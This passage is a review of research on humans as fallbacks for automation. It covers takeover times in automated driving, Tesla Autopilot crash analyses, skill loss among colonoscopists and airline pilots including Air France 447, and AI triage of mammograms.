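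A driver who swerves blindly after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lane after three. So researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what follows the first input, including how hard the driver brakes or steers, how close the car comes to the obstacle, and whether it crashes.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, measured both the speed and the quality of takeovers. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident that blocked the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had 7. For comparison, another 17 employees drove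 the same road by hand and met the same accident without a warning sound.

Drivers given 5 seconds responded after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 for those given 7. The drivers with 7 seconds therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 more for the manoeuvre. With less time, drivers braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spots less. Three of those with 5 seconds were so rushed that they stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder. This did no harm in the simulator because the middle lane was empty, but on a real road some of these drivers could have hit another car.

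The table shows the average peak acceleration from braking and steering combined during the manoeuvre. Higher values mean a harsher manoeuvre, closer to the limit of the tyres' grip.

| Time to the wreck | After automated driving | Driving by hand throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.81 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 5.67 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers coming out of automation manoeuvred two to three times as harshly as those who had been driving. Lack of time cannot fully explain this. The automation group given 7 seconds had about 4.1 seconds left after first acting, more than the manual drivers given 5 seconds had left. They still manoeuvred about twice as harshly, because they lacked knowledge of the scene, especially of what was behind them.

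Because every driver met the same accident, the comparison separates the effect of taking over from the difficulty of the situation. But the experiment was small, with only 13 manual drivers left after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second automation groups was not statistically significant. The harsher driving also doesn't imply a positive competence gap, because the automation could not deal with the wreck at all, so even a driver who swerved too hard did better than the automation would have.

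In the wider literature, too, distraction clearly makes takeovers worse, but the benefit of extra seconds is less certain. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse after doing another task, particularly one that used the same faculties as driving, as reading uses the eyes. The evidence that having less time to take over impairs performance was weak. Weaver and DeLucia still recommend giving drivers more time, which seems sensible because weak evidence of harm doesn't justify leaving people only a few seconds.

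### How much warning is enough

Liang and colleagues list experiments whose researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. With these budgets, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and had about 6 seconds left. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer, the time left after takeover, may be two to three times the takeover time. But that inference depends on which budgets the researchers tested. Of the nine listed studies that compared several budgets, six recommended the longest one tested, so they can't show whether a longer budget would have been better.

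Longer time budgets have received less attention. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* tested 76 people in a simulator and found that 20 seconds was enough to take over, although older drivers took longer to respond and decide. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference by age, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent one. Liang and colleagues mention another experiment in which older people preferred to have 45 seconds rather than 15.

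A manufacturer cannot just choose the longest time budget, because the system has to detect its limit that far ahead. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds and 333 metres in 10. The system can give plenty of notice when a map shows where its permitted road ends. But if a lorry ahead hides a wreck blocking the lane, the sensors may not detect the wreck until a few seconds before impact.

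Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U relation between time budget and outcome. A budget shorter than the takeover time gives a poor outcome, perhaps a collision. As the budget grows, the outcome improves to a peak and then slowly declines. If drivers can't see any reason for a very early request, they may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

The rising half of this curve has some experimental support, but the falling half is mostly a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues include drivers' comfort and satisfaction in the outcome, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak. They say no one has yet measured the curve, and they describe the experiments needed to do so. The inverted U is therefore a reason to explain early requests to drivers, but it hardly justifies making requests late.

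### From simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Most road data come from test drivers, whose job is to supervise experimental vehicles. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from tests in California. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the experiments.

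Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that times on the road can differ substantially from times in simulators. But the test drivers differed in at least two ways. They were in real cars, and they were watching the road and expecting to intervene, whereas most of the experimental participants were busy with something else. That readiness would probably make anyone faster in a simulator too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster, although this figure comes from only a few studies.

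Simulator studies could overestimate or underestimate how long ordinary owners take to resume control. A simulator poses no danger, so people may respond more slowly than they would on a motorway. But they know they are in an experiment, have often practised responding to the request, and are unlikely to be asleep, all of which could make them faster. Zhang and colleagues reasonably suggest that simulator results may correctly identify which conditions slow drivers down even if the number of seconds is wrong. The test drivers' 1.14 seconds is a poor basis for a Level 3 time budget because test drivers must keep watching the road, while Level 3 drivers are allowed to stop.

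### Autopilot's late release of control

In some crashes, Tesla's Autopilot has left the driver almost no time to take over. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles on motorway-type roads. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, which is less time than even the test drivers in California needed to take over.

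Unlike a Level 3 system, Autopilot did not have to warn the driver in advance or keep driving while the driver got ready, so these crashes were not cases of a late takeover request. The relevant time began when the hazard came into view. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, slightly longer than drivers usually get to take over in simulator experiments.

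NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all 11 had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no driver-engagement alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that use of Autopilot. The drivers had apparently satisfied the car's check, which detected hands on the wheel but could not establish whether the driver had noticed a hazard such as a parked fire engine.

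NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) later extended the analysis to 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 109 cases, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of these and at least 10 seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact.

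Some drivers took over without realising it. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have turned the wheel just enough to switch off automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, leaving nobody steering the car. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than 5 seconds later. Competing systems that NHTSA tested suspended their steering when the driver turned the wheel and resumed it afterwards.

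These records cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers of the same cars took over successfully. NHTSA also says that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true crash rate uncertain. The records do establish that several seconds of visibility help little if nothing makes the driver look. Tesla conceded in its December 2023 recall that Autopilot's controls may in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

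### Better alerts and adaptive time budgets

The difficulty of a handover depends partly on design, so better design should be able to reduce it. Alerts have the most supporting evidence. In the few experiments that made the comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a takeover request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. According to the review of 51 studies, alerts reduce takeover time by 65%, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, reduce it by 15%.

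Most of that gain comes from having any audible or vibrating alert, and refining a request that already makes a sound adds little. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' table, drivers who had been watching a video took 2.23 seconds to respond to a sound alone and 1.95 seconds to respond to sound, vibration and a visual signal together. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, indicating the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on takeover time.

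Faster responses might also be of little use if the driving that followed were no better. Weaver and DeLucia found that existing ways of giving drivers information during a takeover did not affect their performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into new kinds of takeover request and more into preparing and training drivers. They also suggest keeping devices out of drivers' hands when urgent takeovers are possible, for instance by showing video on a mounted screen.

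*Adaptive time budgets* address the differences between drivers. The system predicts how long this driver will need in this situation, adds a buffer, and sends the request that far ahead. A driver reading in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. Liang and colleagues propose using information about the traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking.

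The case for this approach is still largely theoretical. The system has to predict how long the driver will need before the driver has done anything, and if it underestimates, a slow driver has too little time. Adding a buffer can make up for some of the error, but more requests will then seem too early. Liang and colleagues rate measures of posture and traffic as well validated, but describe the evidence on gaze and mental state as still emerging.

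Adaptive budgets also apply only when the system has time to give the driver. Liang's thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), restricts them to planned takeovers, such as those for the end of a motorway zone, roadworks or approaching bad weather. It excludes sudden hazards, such as a car ahead braking hard, which it says require an automatic response.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems

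An automated system can give drivers more time to take over by driving slowly, because the car then takes longer to cover the same stretch of road. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which according to Liang's thesis gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, half the distance it covers at 120 km/h. But a system limited to that speed is useful mainly in traffic jams.

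Both companies withdrew these systems from new models in 2026. Mercedes stopped offering Drive Pilot with the revised S-Class and turned to an assistant for everyday city driving, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*. BMW left Personal Pilot L3 out of the revised 7 Series. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand for the 6,000-euro option. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), both companies consider Level 3 expensive and usable in only a few scenarios.

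The equipment is part of the expense. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* lists a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light, along with radar, ultrasonic sensors, detailed live maps and a powerful computer. In March 2026, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that the company would pursue it if a viable business model emerged (S&P Global, 2026).

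None of these reasons is that drivers failed to take over. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved", and the need to give drivers enough time may well have contributed to the low speed limits that made the systems less useful. That is a plausible interpretation of a commercial decision, but the decision is not evidence about how well BMW's or Mercedes's customers took over.

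## Skill lost through disuse

The volunteers in those driving experiments presumably still drove ordinary cars most weeks, so the results show how suddenly having to take over affects people who are in practice. A fallback who has not done the job for months, because the primary controller does it, may also have lost skill.

Three other problems can look much the same from outside:

- *Handover cost* affects even people in full practice. It shrinks if they get a few minutes to work out what is happening, whereas a lost skill does not come back in a few minutes.
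- *Over-reliance* occurs while the machine is running, when a person accepts its advice too readily or stops looking for what it might miss. The same person may still do the task perfectly well alone.
- *Never having learned* the skill is a gap in training. People cannot lose an ability they never had.

To isolate the effect of disuse, a researcher would have to test the same people on the same kind of case before and after a period of automation. Both tests would have to be done with the automation off and give people enough time to understand the situation. Few studies do all of this.

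Some widely reported results concern learning rather than loss of skill. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills*, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The quiz covered what they had just been doing, so the engineers with the assistant had learned less rather than lost a skill. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainee doctors taught with AI did better on later quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors.

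In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila described a clearer example of disuse. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

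In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI help in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

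Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) on the days without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues themselves point out that Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas,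 or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

Another of the study's results fits a change in patients or workload. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the AI on, below the 28.4% they found without it a few months earlier, though the difference is not statistically significant. Such a change would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. So would a real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, which is closer to Budzyń and colleagues' view.

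Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an odd explanation. The doctors did 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, and on AI days they still steered the camera and watched the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors' habit of over-relying on AI continued on days without it, and more practice might not fix that.

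### Later studies found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

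| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, by a rough calculation from the trial's confidence interval, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall.

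The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be better news for doctors who give up AI permanently than for those who serve as a fallback while the machine still does most of the work.

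*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Unassisted detection did not decline, and the doctors who were good at it from the start kept improving. As in the Polish case, doctors worked both with and without AI, so the result counts against a general effect. Pedersen and colleagues object that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill.

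The Japanese data also started an argument about over-reliance. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the unassisted examinations but only 0.7% of the assisted ones, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that there were only 47 such cancers, that most were too large for AI to make a difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in ways the study did not measure. This dispute is about how doctors perform while using AI, so settling it would not show whether they lose skill.

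It seems too early to say that AI has made experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. One study found a worrying fall in performance but had a serious confounder, and the two that found no fall could each have missed one.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly.

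In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. Only two said they ever flew with all the aids off to maintain their skills. None ever practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

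The table shows how often pilots made a significant error without the automation. The first three rows come from the arrival phase, when each pilot had three assignments. The other rows come from the approach and the climb away after an abandoned landing.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed by hand | 7 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude by hand | 5 of 48 |
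| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots still missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did much worse at navigation, and only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a navigation error. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the old equipment. They made errors because they stopped checking the chart, lost track of where they were and missed the next step.

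The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced it. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not find out what. When one heading indicator drifted, only 9 of the 16 diagnosed the problem, although the cockpit had other working heading indicators. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Half of the pilots set off no more than two stall warnings, and the rest set off between 4 and 13.

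These pilots had trouble with the thinking that flying requires, not with the feel for the controls, which Bainbridge had expected to fade. But Casner and colleagues did not test them before their years of flying with automation, and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without it, so some of the errors may have come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from disuse. The 1971 experiment is stronger on that point, but its participants had stopped flying altogether.

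### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight in its final report of July 2012. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

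The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time the continuous stall warning began, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the crew no longer understood what was happening. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain came back less than a minute later, and none of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

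The autopilot had been flying with reliable speed readings and computers that prevented a stall, but the co-pilots had neither when they took over. The flight controls had switched to a backup mode in which the pilot could raise the nose too far. In this mode, the pilot had to correct roll actively, while pitch needed little correction. The stick gave no sign of falling speed, whereas in a conventional aircraft the pilot has to pull back more and more as it slows. The aircraft was also at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small.

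The aircraft was still flyable. The BEA says the situation called for moderate control inputs, mostly to keep the wings level. The thrust was too low to hold the speed for long, but the crew had time to correct that.

BEA's account of why they failed involves training, displays and surprise. It does not say how much each contributed.

BEA found that the co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. They had not practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had rehearsed a loss of airspeed some months before, but without the many failure messages that appeared on the night of the accident. The crew never connected what they saw with the procedure they had learned. BEA says that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills, so some skill may have been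 lost through disuse. But the co-pilots had never had a proper chance to learn most of the skills it describes.

The displays and alerts made the diagnosis harder. The crew received no message that the speed readings had failed, and one message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made them fear flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and then came back directing the pilot to raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have drowned out everything else. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

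BEA links surprise to the large, rough control movements in the first seconds and to the breakdown of teamwork that followed, when the co-pilots stopped telling each other what they were trying to do. Other crews would probably have reacted in similar ways. In the earlier incidents that BEA examined, almost every crew that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none of the crews who lost their speed readings in cruise carried out the emergency manoeuvre.

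The accident is therefore poor evidence for disuse by itself, though writers on automation often use it that way. It fits Bainbridge's wider argument better, because the crew had to take over a degraded aircraft, without warning, in conditions where they had hardly ever flown by hand.

### Does practice help?

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator. There is less evidence than one might expect that either works.

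In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had recently practised flying by hand did not fly significantly better than the others during the arrival and approach. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three failures. The study had 16 pilots, who reported their own practice habits, so it can't show that practice is useless. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline drills cover a few familiar failures and so don't prepare pilots for others. They still recommend more frequent practice, especially of navigation and diagnosis, and mention computer-based simulators as a promising way to provide it.

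The colonoscopy studies unintentionally tested regular practice, because the Polish and Japanese doctors continued doing unassisted examinations. The Japanese doctors retained their skill but the Polish doctors may not have, so alternating between assisted and unassisted examinations is not guaranteed to prevent skill loss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

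Bainbridge also noted that simulators can't rehearse a fault nobody has thought of. Air France 447 suggests that training can fail even for known faults. Loss of airspeed readings had its own procedure and training session, but the training didn't resemble the real event closely enough for the crew to recognise it. BEA concludes that the fault can appear in too many ways for pilots to train for them all, and that people who know the scenario in advance don't experience the shock.

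Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. BEA similarly argued that a better grasp of the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped the crew see that they were trading speed for height and had to descend. This seems the most promising kind of drill, combined with surprises that trainees can't predict, but that judgement is drawn from one accident, and no experiment described here has tested it.

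### The effect of a more reliable machine

The less often a machine fails, the less practice its fallback gets. Pilots on long flights get little practice even when nothing fails. In the six months before the accident, the captain of Air France 447 had flown 346 hours and made 18 landings, and the co-pilot in the left seat had flown 204 hours and made 9. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

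Reliable automation may also weaken attention. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues think this shows that pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing lose the ability to sort out its failures. It could also mean that inattentive pilots are worse at diagnosis with or without automation.

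None of these studies compared a more reliable machine with a less reliable one, so they cannot show that reliability itself causes skill loss. The closest evidence comes from the accountants, whose software had done the work for a decade, but they are a single case.

A more reliable machine may still do less harm overall, even with such a loss of skill. The total harm from disuse is the number of calls on the fallback multiplied by the extra loss on each call. If a better machine halves the calls, the total rises only if the loss per call more than doubles. Colonoscopy offers a rough example. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by 4.2 points at American veterans' hospitals that received AI. If detection rose by 4.2 points whenever AI was on and fell by the full 6 points seen in Poland whenever it was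 off, doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as AI was on in at least about 60% of examinations.

That calculation treats all examinations alike, which is reasonable when the AI is off on a schedule. It is much less reassuring when automation shuts off because something has gone wrong, as on Air France 447, because the few decisions left to people may then be the ones where lost skill does the most harm.

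## Doctors who receive the cases a machine leaves

In the colonoscopy studies, the doctor carried out every examination and the AI only marked suspicious spots. Breast screening comes closer to a true handover because software can classify a mammogram (a breast X-ray) on its own. A clinic could let the software decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a radiologist, an arrangement researchers call *decision referral*. The radiologist is then the fallback for the images that are hardest for the software.

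Two measures describe how well a reader, whether a person or a program, performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers the reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader clears. A reader who flags more women usually catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so it is hard to improve both measures at once.

### Two thresholds and an uncertain middle

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested decision referral on past examinations from Germany's screening programme. In that programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a conference discusses any case that either finds suspicious. In the simulation, software took over part of one radiologist's work. It gave each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determined how the examination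 was handled.

1. Below the lower threshold, the software classified the examination as normal.
2. Above the upper threshold, it classified the examination as suspicious. This part is called the safety net, because it can catch cancers that a radiologist would miss.
3. Between the thresholds, the radiologist decided, without seeing the software's classification.

With the main version's thresholds, 97% of the cancers in a separate set of examinations scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the normal examinations scored below the upper one. Leibig and colleagues then applied both thresholds to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two centres whose data had not been used to train the software.

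| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the software closes as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to save more work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the main combination did better than either. This is possible because the software makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous examinations with middle scores, which it has to divide with a single cut-off when it works alone. On examinations with scores at either end, it is more accurate than the radiologists. In a random pair of one cancer and one normal examination, the cancer has the higher score 95% of the time across all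 examinations, and 98% of the time when those with middle scores are excluded.

In the table, decision referral differs from the single radiologist only at the ends, so its gains of 2.6 points in sensitivity and 1.0 point in specificity come entirely from the software doing better there. Comparing decision referral with the software alone measures the competence gap, because the two differ only in the middle. The radiologists added 5.2 points of sensitivity and 3.0 of specificity there, so the gap is negative for both measures. About 35% of the normal examinations fell in the middle, so the radiologists' specificity on those was roughly 8 or 9 points higher than the software's.

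These figures don't cover cancers that both original radiologists missed, because the researchers left those out of the data. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

### Finding the scores at which a doctor does better

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping one that worked well. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a more systematic method, CoDoC, which can be added to any diagnostic AI that produces a score. CoDoC applies the general rule separately at each score, handing over only if the fallback is likely to do better.

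CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. If a woman's score is just above the AI's cut-off, the AI would recall her for more tests. Handing her case to the clinician changes that decision only if the clinician would clear her, which helps her if she is healthy and harms her if she has cancer.

Suppose the past cases at this score include 1,000 healthy women, 900 of whom the clinician cleared, and 10 women with cancer, 4 of whom the clinician cleared. Handing over would spare 900 women a needless recall but miss 4 cancers. If the designer counts one missed cancer as 100 needless recalls, the clinician's advantage is 900 − 400 = 500, so CoDoC defers to the clinician. If a missed cancer counts as 300 needless recalls, the advantage is 900 − 1,200 = −300, so the case stays with the AI. Below the cut-off, handing over helps when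 the clinician catches a cancer the AI would have cleared, and hurts when the clinician recalls a healthy woman.

Real data contain few cancers at any one score, so many different thresholds can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference compared with trying thresholds directly when there were plenty of past cases, but it helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

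The main British test used records of 25,856 women. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, and the AI alone had 64.9% and 93.9%. When CoDoC chose which examinations went to the double readers, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, and the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. These sensitivities are lower than the German ones because the British test counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those no radiologist had spotted.

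In women over 70, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the radiologist. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it deferred more of these women's examinations and recovered much of the loss, but its specificity did not exceed the radiologist's.

The method did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it on chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using AI systems from five manufacturers. All five systems did better than the radiologists on average. Deferring some cases to the radiologists still significantly improved specificity for three of the systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 points, without a significant loss of sensitivity.

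For the other two systems, CoDoC brought no significant improvement. To find out whether a better rule existed, the researchers let the method defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, fitted to the same cases used to test it. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. No rule based only on the AI's score could have done much better, though a rule that also used the image or the patient's history might have. These two systems were the most accurate of the five, which suggests that radiologists may have less to add as the AI improves.

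### What replayed decisions leave out

Both of these studies used *replayed decisions*, meaning that when the system deferred an examination, the researchers looked up what the original radiologist had decided, sometimes years earlier, instead of giving the case to a doctor to read. The original radiologists had been working through ordinary screening lists, mostly of healthy women, and did not know which examinations would be difficult for software.

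Like the expert records used in learning to defer, replayed decisions capture case difficulty but not the other parts of the shortfall. Difficulty alone can make a large difference to how often doctors make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Korean hospital's routine reports with the final diagnoses of 3,623 strokes. The researchers classed some of the strokes as challenging, mainly because they were small. The reports missed 4.1% of these and 0.6% of the others.

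Decision referral would also change the radiologist's workload. A radiologist who gets only the uncertain third of examinations has more time for each one. But with no easy ones in between, the radiologist may tire sooner and, over the years, may become less familiar with what a normal breast looks like. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that simulated workflows assume a changed workload has no effect on how well people read.

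Much of the evidence for triage depends on that assumption. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies and found that AI triage kept cancer detection steady while cutting recalls by 11%. All but one of the triage studies it reviewed were simulations on past data.

The mix of cases can change too. In laboratory studies of visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. If that applies here, removing healthy women from the list could help radiologists find the remaining cancers, but it might also make them recall more healthy women. How much the mix changes depends on the design. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common in their middle group as in the whole population, presumably because the safety net had already removed the most obvious cancers.

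If the list still includes those cancers, cancer is much more common on it than in screening overall. This can be worked out from figures in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women overall, but in 14.2 of every 1,000 whose examinations the AI had not tagged as normal. Replaying past decisions cannot show how such a change affects radiologists, because those who made the decisions never experienced it.

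One experiment did give deferred cases to people, though they were not doctors and the images were not medical. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI sorted the empty photographs from the others and deferred the roughly 1% on which it was least reliable. The researchers recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 deferred photographs. They varied whether people learned that the AI had deferred a photograph and whether people saw the AI's prediction.

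| What people were told | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI's output | 58.4% |
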